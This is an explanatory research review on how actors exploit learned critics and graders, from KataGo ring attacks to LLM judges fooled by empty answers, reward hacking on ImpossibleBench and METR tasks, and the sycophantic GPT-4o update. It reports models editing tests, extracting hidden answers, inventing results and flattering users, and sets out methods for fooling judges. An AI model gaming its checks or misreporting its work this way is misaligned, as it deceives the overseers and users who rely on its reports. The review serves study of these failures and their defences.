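The evidence that such positions were rare is indirect. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate then fell steadily, and the attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. The large effect of such a small share suggests that these positions had been much rarer in KataGo's earlier training.

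KataGo learns through self-play, training its critic on the results of games against itself. There were reasons to expect this to remove weaknesses: self-play resembles adversarial training, because each side tries to win, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

In real self-play, however, a program's opponent has the same blind spot. If both sides evaluate an endangered ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the critic receives few results that would correct the error. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to have already found and eliminated easy exploits. That is reasonable for mistakes that can be exposed when KataGo plays against itself, but misjudging the ring apparently wasn't one of them.

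The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where self-play can keep returning to the same strategies. It occurs even though some researchers had argued that Go becomes less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve, so that a stronger player beats a weaker one more reliably. Their argument had also been a more specific reason for optimism.

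### Two added stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for something closer to the altered panda photograph. They searched for positions in which adding one or two stones made no real difference to the game but led a Go program to choose a bad move. They counted only mistakes that would be obvious even to a beginner. They tested programs on thousands of such positions, and the programs made these mistakes even when they searched ahead.

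According to Wang and colleagues, the study's attack misled KataGo only when KataGo examined fewer than 50 positions per move. They also considered the attack unrealistic, because the altered game record implied that KataGo had just chosen a pointless move, and an attacker who could make KataGo play a chosen move could make it resign instead. Gilmer and colleagues had raised a similar objection to attacks that make small pixel changes.

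Lan and colleagues showed that Go programs, like image classifiers, make errors close to positions they handle well. Wang and colleagues showed that an opponent restricted to legal moves could play a whole game in a way that led the program into an error. Only the second study provides direct evidence about winning games. It is also the better comparison for a robot, which has to produce its critic's inputs through its own actions.

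### Three defences and the attacks that followed

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the retrained KataGo. The attacker began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move with a slightly different version of the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go seemed unusually favourable for defence because the programs play far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and the researchers already knew which weakness to remove.

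The first defence was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. By December 2023, this had lasted a year, and the share of such games had risen to a few tenths of a percent. The second was a simulated arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because a rule learned for small neighbourhoods could fail on large groups.

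| Defended program | Attacker | Attacker's computation as a share of the program's | Win rate (positions examined per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
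| After nine rounds | New attacker from outside the series | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The transformer's row differs because the transformer had much less training than KataGo, and because the attacker's total includes the compute used for the original attack. The further training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer did. Without any training against the transformer, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it.

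In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating positions forbids this. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The other attacks in the table all use some form of the ring. People find these variations similar and equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to another.

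The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 positions, the original attacker beat the original KataGo in 97% of games, while the new attacker from outside the series beat the program from the arms race in only 4%. Training against any fixed attack also took little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find attacks using less computation.

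The transformer result makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. The researchers consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. They also cite a program by other researchers that combines the two designs and handles ring positions better but is still vulnerable. The latest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't apply to later versions.

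### An opponent compared with an actor

KataGo's search is a reason not to expect disaster whenever a planner uses a learned critic. The search can examine millions of positions and favours moves that the critic rates highly, yet more search makes KataGo stronger. Several things probably help. The search follows the exact rules of Go, so it can't choose a plan that depends on an impossible move. It also averages the critic's estimates over many continuations instead of using only the highest one. Most importantly, the critic was trained on the results of games played with this kind of search, so a move it overrated could lose a game, and training on that loss could lower the estimate.

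This correction worked for mistakes that came up in KataGo's games against itself. The ring came up too rarely for this to work, and it took an opponent trained specifically against KataGo to expose the weakness. KataGo had this weakness despite its superhuman playing record, and searching more deeply did not remove it.

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the attacker had an incentive to find KataGo's mistakes from the start, whereas a tidying robot can earn a high score by tidying. Like the robot, the attacker could have earned its reward without a trick, by playing better Go than KataGo, but that would have been extremely difficult, and it learned the trick first.

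The attacker's access also resembled an actor's more than an outsider's, because it could query a fixed critic freely and play as many games as the computing budget allowed. More access can make the search for an attack much faster. In simulated football, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, found that attackers with access to a target's internal activations did as well after 5 million steps as others did after 50 million.

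The Hopper experiments had no opponent, and the critic still failed because the actor relied on its estimates to choose movements that nobody could test. A language model trained on a fixed reward model falls between Hopper and Go. It can try any answer and receive a score, but the score comes from the critic, so there is no equivalent of a lost game to correct the critic's mistakes.

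## How often do language models exploit the models and tests that grade them?

Suppose a developer asks a language model to write a sorting program and explain how it works. A script can run the program on ten lists and check the results, but no script can tell whether the explanation is clear, so the developer has another language model grade it. The script is a fixed scorer, which applies a rule that somebody wrote down. Unit tests (short checks that a piece of code returns the right result) and programs that measure how fast code runs are also fixed scorers. The model that grades the explanation is a learned critic.

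If the language model passes the script by storing the ten sorted lists in its program, the script has still applied its rule correctly, but the rule didn't cover enough cases. Exploits like this show how readily a model takes a shortcut. Evidence about how learned judgement fails has to come from reward models and language-model judges, because a script like this one isn't learned.

### Empty answers at the top of the rankings

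Chatbot developers compete on automatic rankings, where a language model judges the answers. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, gives each chatbot 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each response with one from a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction. A person would never prefer such a text, because it doesn't answer the instructions.

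Texts that praised themselves or asked the judge for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a text that copied the layout of the judge's form and included a made-up instruction and blank answers, so that the judge failed to identify which part was the submission. This text won 76.8% of comparisons.

A random search improved it further by trying small changes to an added opening and keeping those that made the judge's verdict more favourable. The search needed no access to the judge's weights and never used the ranking's instructions. The improved version won 86.5% of comparisons, while the best chatbot with verified results had won 57.5%. On two other rankings, the same method scored 83.0 against a previous best of 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 against 8.96.

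The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. The correction made this exploit more effective because the handwritten text was so short. Without the correction, the text won 59.5% of comparisons, 17 points fewer.

Scores that aren't adjusted for answer length can also mislead. OpenAI adjusts for length on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the test's criteria. According to figures in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 64.2, about a point more than GPT-5, with answers 45% longer. After the adjustment, it scored 50.9, nearly seven points less than GPT-5. Some of the extra length may have been useful to patients, so the adjusted score isn't necessarily accurate.

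Zheng and colleagues set out to cheat, like the researchers who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, so their experiment doesn't show how often developers cheat on rankings. Anyone who read the winning texts would also have noticed that something was wrong. But these rankings had been popular partly because they agreed closely with human votes on real chatbots, and that agreement did not extend to texts that no real chatbot would write.

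### A judge that accepted blank answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model found a simpler exploit that nobody had designed. The model was learning to answer reasoning questions. A judge, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it classified the two as matching and 0 otherwise.

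The training run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The researchers read the responses and found that the model had stopped solving problems. It wrote only phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

If the problems are hard enough, a model can get more reward from an exploit like this than from trying to solve them. In later tests, the same judge accepted an average of 66.8% of empty answers. Suppose it also accepted every correct solution and rejected every other wrong one. A model that could solve 40% of its problems would then get an average reward of 0.40 for trying and 0.67 for giving empty answers. A model that could solve 80% would get more reward by trying, unless it found one of the phrases that the judge accepted more than 90% of the time on certain sets of questions.

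For those later tests, Zhao and colleagues gave 12 judges ten empty answers: a blank space, punctuation marks and introductory phrases. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Because the answers were empty, every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows eight of the judges and their accuracy on VerifyBench, a test made of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one empty answer on one set of questions | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
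|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts the other columns. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Claude 4 Sonnet and Multi-sub RM, a smaller model trained specifically for grading, have the same accuracy, but their false-positive rates differ by a factor of 11.

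When a judge supplies rewards, its highest acceptance rate for any phrase probably matters more than its average, because training favours whichever phrase works best. General-Verifier looks fairly safe on average, but it accepted one phrase 87% of the time on the competition problems.

Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real answers hardly agreed with people's. The acceptance rate for empty answers rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

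*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes such weaknesses to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response, which larger models do more. A judge that has worked out the right answer might then compare that answer, instead of the response, with the reference and report a match. One of Zhao's results fits this explanation. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

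All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well reject the same ten answers. But Zhao and colleagues searched automatically for phrases similar in meaning to those ten and found more that worked, including one that GPT-4o accepted for 16.1% of the arithmetic questions.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release.

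OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

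An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and feedback has a weight of 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though both signals score each answer as before.

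The judge in Zhao's training run misapplied its standard when it accepted a blank answer. But if people really do press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up would reward flattery. The fault would then lie in the standard itself, as in Byrnes's morphine example.

Such a fault is also hard to detect with tests that use the same standard. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

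The episode is useful evidence because it happened during a routine product update, not in a test of whether a model would exploit its rewards. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the product each week. But OpenAI's account doesn't show how often the model flattered users before and after the update, or separate the effect of the feedback signal from that of the other changes, which included newer data and a different use of the model's memory of past conversations.

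### Tests that no honest program can pass

With fixed scorers, researchers can make cheating unmistakable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the unit tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions rather than the tests. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the ideal pass rate is 0%.

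When researchers changed one expected value in the tests for SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks. It passed 54% when they instead added a test that contradicted another. On LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short and self-contained, it passed only 2.9% with one changed value.

Some models edited the tests, although the researchers had told them not to. Others wrote programs that recognised the exact test and returned the expected answer. Other programs returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or tracked how often the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly. In the tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, used all of these methods. Editing a test tampers with the scorer, while the other methods exploit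 how little a unit test checks.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. For o3, the strict prompt lowered the rate from above 85% to 33%. None of the prompts had a statistically significant effect on performance on the original tasks. The 76% rate on SWE-bench came from a strict prompt, so careful wording doesn't always prevent cheating.

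The models also exploited tests less often when they could flag a task for a person and end the attempt. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate across all the models from 33% to 38%, perhaps because a model is more likely to exploit the tests after an honest attempt fails.

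*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes tasks other than programming. In one of its eight settings, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. In a third, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and made up a summary of the missing article.

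Every leading model they tested sometimes took such opportunities in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Like those of *ImpossibleBench*, the results measure willingness to take a shortcut, because none of the settings requires a model to fool a learned critic.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Both of these studies built opportunities to cheat into their tasks. METR, a research organisation, instead encounters cheating while testing what AI models can do. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time.

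In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results vary greatly depending on how METR treats cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
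| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as successes gives a figure far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

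GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR doesn't give the rate, and thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

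According to Zhong and colleagues, METR reported in 2025 that models such as o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, a model replaced the function the scorer used to measure elapsed time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

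Nobody was training GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's scores, so rewards from these tasks didn't cause the cheating. The model may have learned to cheat on other tests during its training, or it may have inferred from each task's description that the aim was a high score.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

In *ImpossibleBench*, the more capable models generally had higher cheating rates, possibly because some exploits take skill. For example, a model has to be able to navigate a large software project to rig the tests in it.

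Training also affects how often models exploit their specifications. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models with versions that developers had trained further, using reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the further-trained version exploited its specification more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The DeepSeek pair's increase of 56%, for example, would raise a rate of 20% to about 31%. On average, rates rose by 43% outside programming and roughly quadrupled in programming tasks, which had also been a large part of the training. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, since some of the original models got stuck in the harder settings before they had a chance to cheat.

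Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort cheated more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models, however, cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

By contrast, newer models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cheated less than older ones. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of later tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible programming problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time and Opus 4.6 24.0%.

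OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by having it rewrite the last turn of past conversations and using another model to label the results. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, this method predicted about 30% fewer cases of misreporting completed work for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. In coding work inside OpenAI, however, it predicted more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, although the absolute rate was low. OpenAI has also seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and invent research results. In one case, the model wrote in a draft paper that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only been given the expected answer. OpenAI suspects that one cause is the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings.

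Greater capability makes more exploits possible, but how often a model uses them also seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

Some of the apparent declines could also be failures of detection. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on known cases of cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. If a monitor performed as it did on SWE-bench and raised no false alarms, the true rate of cheating would be 1.5 to 2.4 times the measured rate. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The monitors are themselves learned critics, so training a model to satisfy them would put optimisation pressure on them too.

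### Rates in training and rates in tests

The rates above for fixed scorers come from finished models, not from models training on those scores. There are fewer direct observations of language models training on learned critics, but exploitation recurs in them. Zhao's model ended up writing empty answers, gold scores eventually fell in Gao's experiments, and one of Raychev's writers kept reusing the same opening line. Some exploitation is probably the normal outcome of enough training on a fixed learned critic. Its severity ranges from a repeated opening line to a model that no longer does its task.

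The share of training runs that go badly wrong is much less certain. Researchers have more reason to write about a run that collapsed than about one that went smoothly, and developers can stop a run or change its rewards when they notice a problem. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it described the flattery episode. A failure bad enough to force a withdrawal was therefore not extremely rare, but a single case can't establish a rate, and milder failures may have gone unnoticed.

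The high rates for fixed scorers depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A model's overall cheating rate is the share of tasks on which it can cheat multiplied by how often it cheats when it can. *ImpossibleBench* uses only tasks on which a model can cheat but can't succeed honestly. If 2% of a company's programming tasks were like these, and its model cheated on 76% of them, about 1.5% of all its programming tasks would involve this kind of cheating. METR didn't design its tasks to tempt models, so its results are better evidence that cheating also occurs when nobody is trying to provoke it. But its tasks still have a score to reach, which many everyday requests don't.

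A small share of faulty tests could matter more in training than in use. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, 20 of which have tests that reject every correct program. It solves 60% of the other 980 honestly and at first cheats on 5% of the faulty ones. On average, one pass through the tasks produces 588 rewarded honest programs and one rewarded cheat. Only cheating can earn a reward on the 20 faulty tasks, even though it accounts for just one of the 589 rewarded programs.

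## Which measures reduce the exploitation of a learned critic, and by how much?

A developer who knew which 20 of the 1,000 programming tasks had faulty tests could remove the reward for cheating by deleting those tasks. Nobody has a similar list of a learned critic's mistakes. Developers can still select less strongly for the critic's score, make the critic harder to fool, retrain it as the actor changes, or add checks that don't depend on it.

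### Less optimisation pressure

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose before it fell, so a developer could have kept the gain by stopping training at the peak. The critic's score keeps rising past the peak, so people have to judge the outputs separately to find it. If the current model's answers have begun to lose to an earlier version's 55% of the time, the developer needs nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, and has to repeat the test throughout training. Early stopping also does little about rare failures, since a model can be at its best on average and still give a dangerous answer once in 10,000.

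A KL penalty had about the same effect in those experiments, but too strong a penalty also prevents real improvement, as happened with Raychev's story writers. A quantilizer gives a firmer guarantee because it limits how much more common any output can become, but the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If a model already cheats on 5% of its tasks and the critic rates cheating highly, a quantilizer that samples from the best-scored 10% could cheat on half of its tasks.

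Another approach is to make the critic itself cautious. The simulated Hopper robots described earlier failed because their critic overrated movements that the stored data didn't contain. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics to give such actions low scores. For each recorded step, they added a penalty to the critic's usual training error:

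α · (log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᵣ))

Here *a*ᵣ is the recorded action, the sum covers every action available in situation *s*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate for any action. Training shrinks the penalty by lowering high estimates in general and raising the estimate for the recorded action.

Suppose there are only two actions, one recorded and one unfamiliar. If their estimates are equal, the penalty pushes the unfamiliar action's estimate down and the recorded action's estimate up, each with a force of 0.5α. If the unfamiliar action's estimate is 3 points higher, the force is 0.95α. The penalty therefore most strongly lowers the estimates of the unfamiliar actions that look best, which are the ones an actor would otherwise choose.

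Kumar and colleagues reported that their agents often earned two to five times as much reward as agents trained with earlier methods, especially on complex data. But the penalty applies to unfamiliar improvements as well as unfamiliar mistakes. A tidying robot trained this way on recordings of people picking up clothes would probably avoid the dust sheet, and it would also avoid any better way of tidying that nobody had recorded.

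### Fresh judgements on what the actor does now

A critic trained only once may have to judge behaviour that did not exist when it was trained. Developers can instead keep sampling the actor's behaviour, ask people to judge it, and retrain the critic on their judgements. If the tidying robot has started covering messes with dust sheets, labelled photographs of sheeted rooms should correct the critic, provided the people labelling them have looked under the sheets. If they see only the photographs, they will make the same mistake as the critic, and retraining will reinforce it.

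FAR.AI warned that an actor might exploit a reward model faster than people could correct it. A commenter disagreed and argued that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model if the feedback is frequent enough. The model only has to be right about what the current actor does, and each round of judgements allows a little more optimisation. The method does need people whom the actor can't fool. On this view, poor robustness just means developers need more data, and the commenter thought more powerful models were needing less.

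One of FAR.AI's researchers partly accepted this but thought that the difference in the amount of data needed could be enormous. Suppose exploits combine up to 20 visual tricks, such as sheets, posters and dim lighting. If the critic needs one correction per trick, people have to provide 20, but if it needs one for every combination, they have to provide more than a million. The researcher pointed out that in the second case people might as well reward the actor directly, without a critic. The researcher also saw no reason why retraining on exploits that an actor happens to find should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which has made models less vulnerable but not secure.

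The two also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model would do. The commenter expected a somewhat less useful product, which companies would notice early and have commercial reasons to fix. The researcher worried about tasks at which developers want a model to outperform people. These would require long training, and collecting enough fresh human judgements might cost too much, so developers would have to rely on the critic. Once training had rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might remove it or just teach the actor to hide it better.

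The flattering version of GPT-4o partly supports each of them. OpenAI noticed the problem and began withdrawing the update within days, as the commenter would expect. But part of the problem apparently came from users' ratings, so collecting more such ratings would not have fixed it.

Developers could also use fresh judgements to prevent bad behaviour from ever being rewarded in the final model. The researcher suggested the following procedure:

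1. Train the actor for a while on the current reward model.
2. Ask people to judge what the actor now does, and retrain the reward model on their answers.
3. Return the actor to its state before step 1, and train it again on the new reward model.
4. Move on only when people approve of the result.

This would take more resources than ordinary training, and the researcher thought the extra amount would be a useful measure of how much robustness is lacking.

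The commenter pointed out that developers can also train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The researcher suspected this would only make the problem implicit and suggested testing it with an experiment like Gao's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later reported such a test, in which quality still rose and then fell.

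### A critic that learns to find errors

A program that can check facts can provide some of the fresh judgements that people would otherwise have to make. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model and its critic together. In the main experiment, the language model wrote short biographies. The critic named a claim in each one that was probably false, and a separate validator checked that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim was false, the critic got a reward of 1 and the language model got 0. Otherwise the rewards were swapped.

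The researchers wanted biographies with no errors at all, which normally means checking every claim. But a biography is free of errors exactly when its weakest claim is true. They therefore trained the writer to do well against the critic that was best at finding false claims:

maximise over writers, minimise over critics: expected value of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*)

Here *s* is the request, *a* is the biography, and *c* is the claim the critic picks. *R* is 1 if the claim passes the check and 0 if it fails.

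The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. FactScore is the share of a biography's claims that are correct.

| Training method | FactScore | Correct claims | False claims | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every claim (FactTune-FS) | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
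| Critic trained with the writer | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

Using the trained critic gave slightly better results than checking every claim, which took 5.7 times as many checks. The difference in the number of checks grows with the length of the text, because the critic flags the same number of claims per biography however long it is.

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it needed to keep learning. With a smaller writer, the frozen critic produced a slightly higher FactScore than the critic that kept learning (0.825 compared with 0.817), but partly because the writer said less. The writer made 17.8 correct claims per biography with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning and 19.6 before any training.

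The same thing happened in programming, where the critic proposed test cases that might expose a bug. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The resulting programs differed less. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the model solved 93.3% of problems with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

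The method shifts much of the trust from the critic to the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. FactScore both supplied the training verdicts and measured the results, so the experiment could not detect a writer that had learned to exploit FactScore. The method is also limited because many tasks have no validator. Wikipedia can be used to check a date of birth, for example, but not whether an explanation is clear.

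### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tries to remove a critic's weaknesses before an actor finds them. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [maximum over δ of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

As before, *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *J* the error. δ is a change to the image that alters no pixel value by more than ε. For each training image, the inner step searches for the permitted change that most increases the error, usually by following the gradient several times. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. As the network improves, the inner step finds new attacks, so the network trains on attacks against its current weights.

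RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well adversarial training works by running a standard set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on each model. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The model by Madry and colleagues gets 87.14% and 44.04%. The best model on the list in April 2026 got 93.68% and 73.71%. It was introduced in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

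The next table compares the leading robust models with the best ordinary ones. The ImageNet figures and the ordinary models' accuracies come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Robust model, unaltered pictures | Robust model, attacked pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
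| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet model's 62.12% may be slightly too high. The model uses a technique called MeanSparse, and an attack designed specifically for a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 reduced that model's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

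Robust models have lower ordinary accuracy than the best ordinary models, partly because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same designs, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points, less than half the average gap to the best ordinary model.

The trade-off for robustness has improved since 2023. A robust ImageNet classifier makes fewer errors than an ordinary one once attacks exceed about 16% of all inputs, down from about 28% with FAR.AI's figures. The new threshold is still far above the attack rates on the open web. It is more relevant to a critic used to train an actor, because training selects all of the actor's outputs for their score.

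The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures, and an actor may need only one reliable exploit. Most actors also aren't limited to small pixel changes. A dust sheet changes a picture by much more than 8/255, and a language model can rewrite its whole answer.

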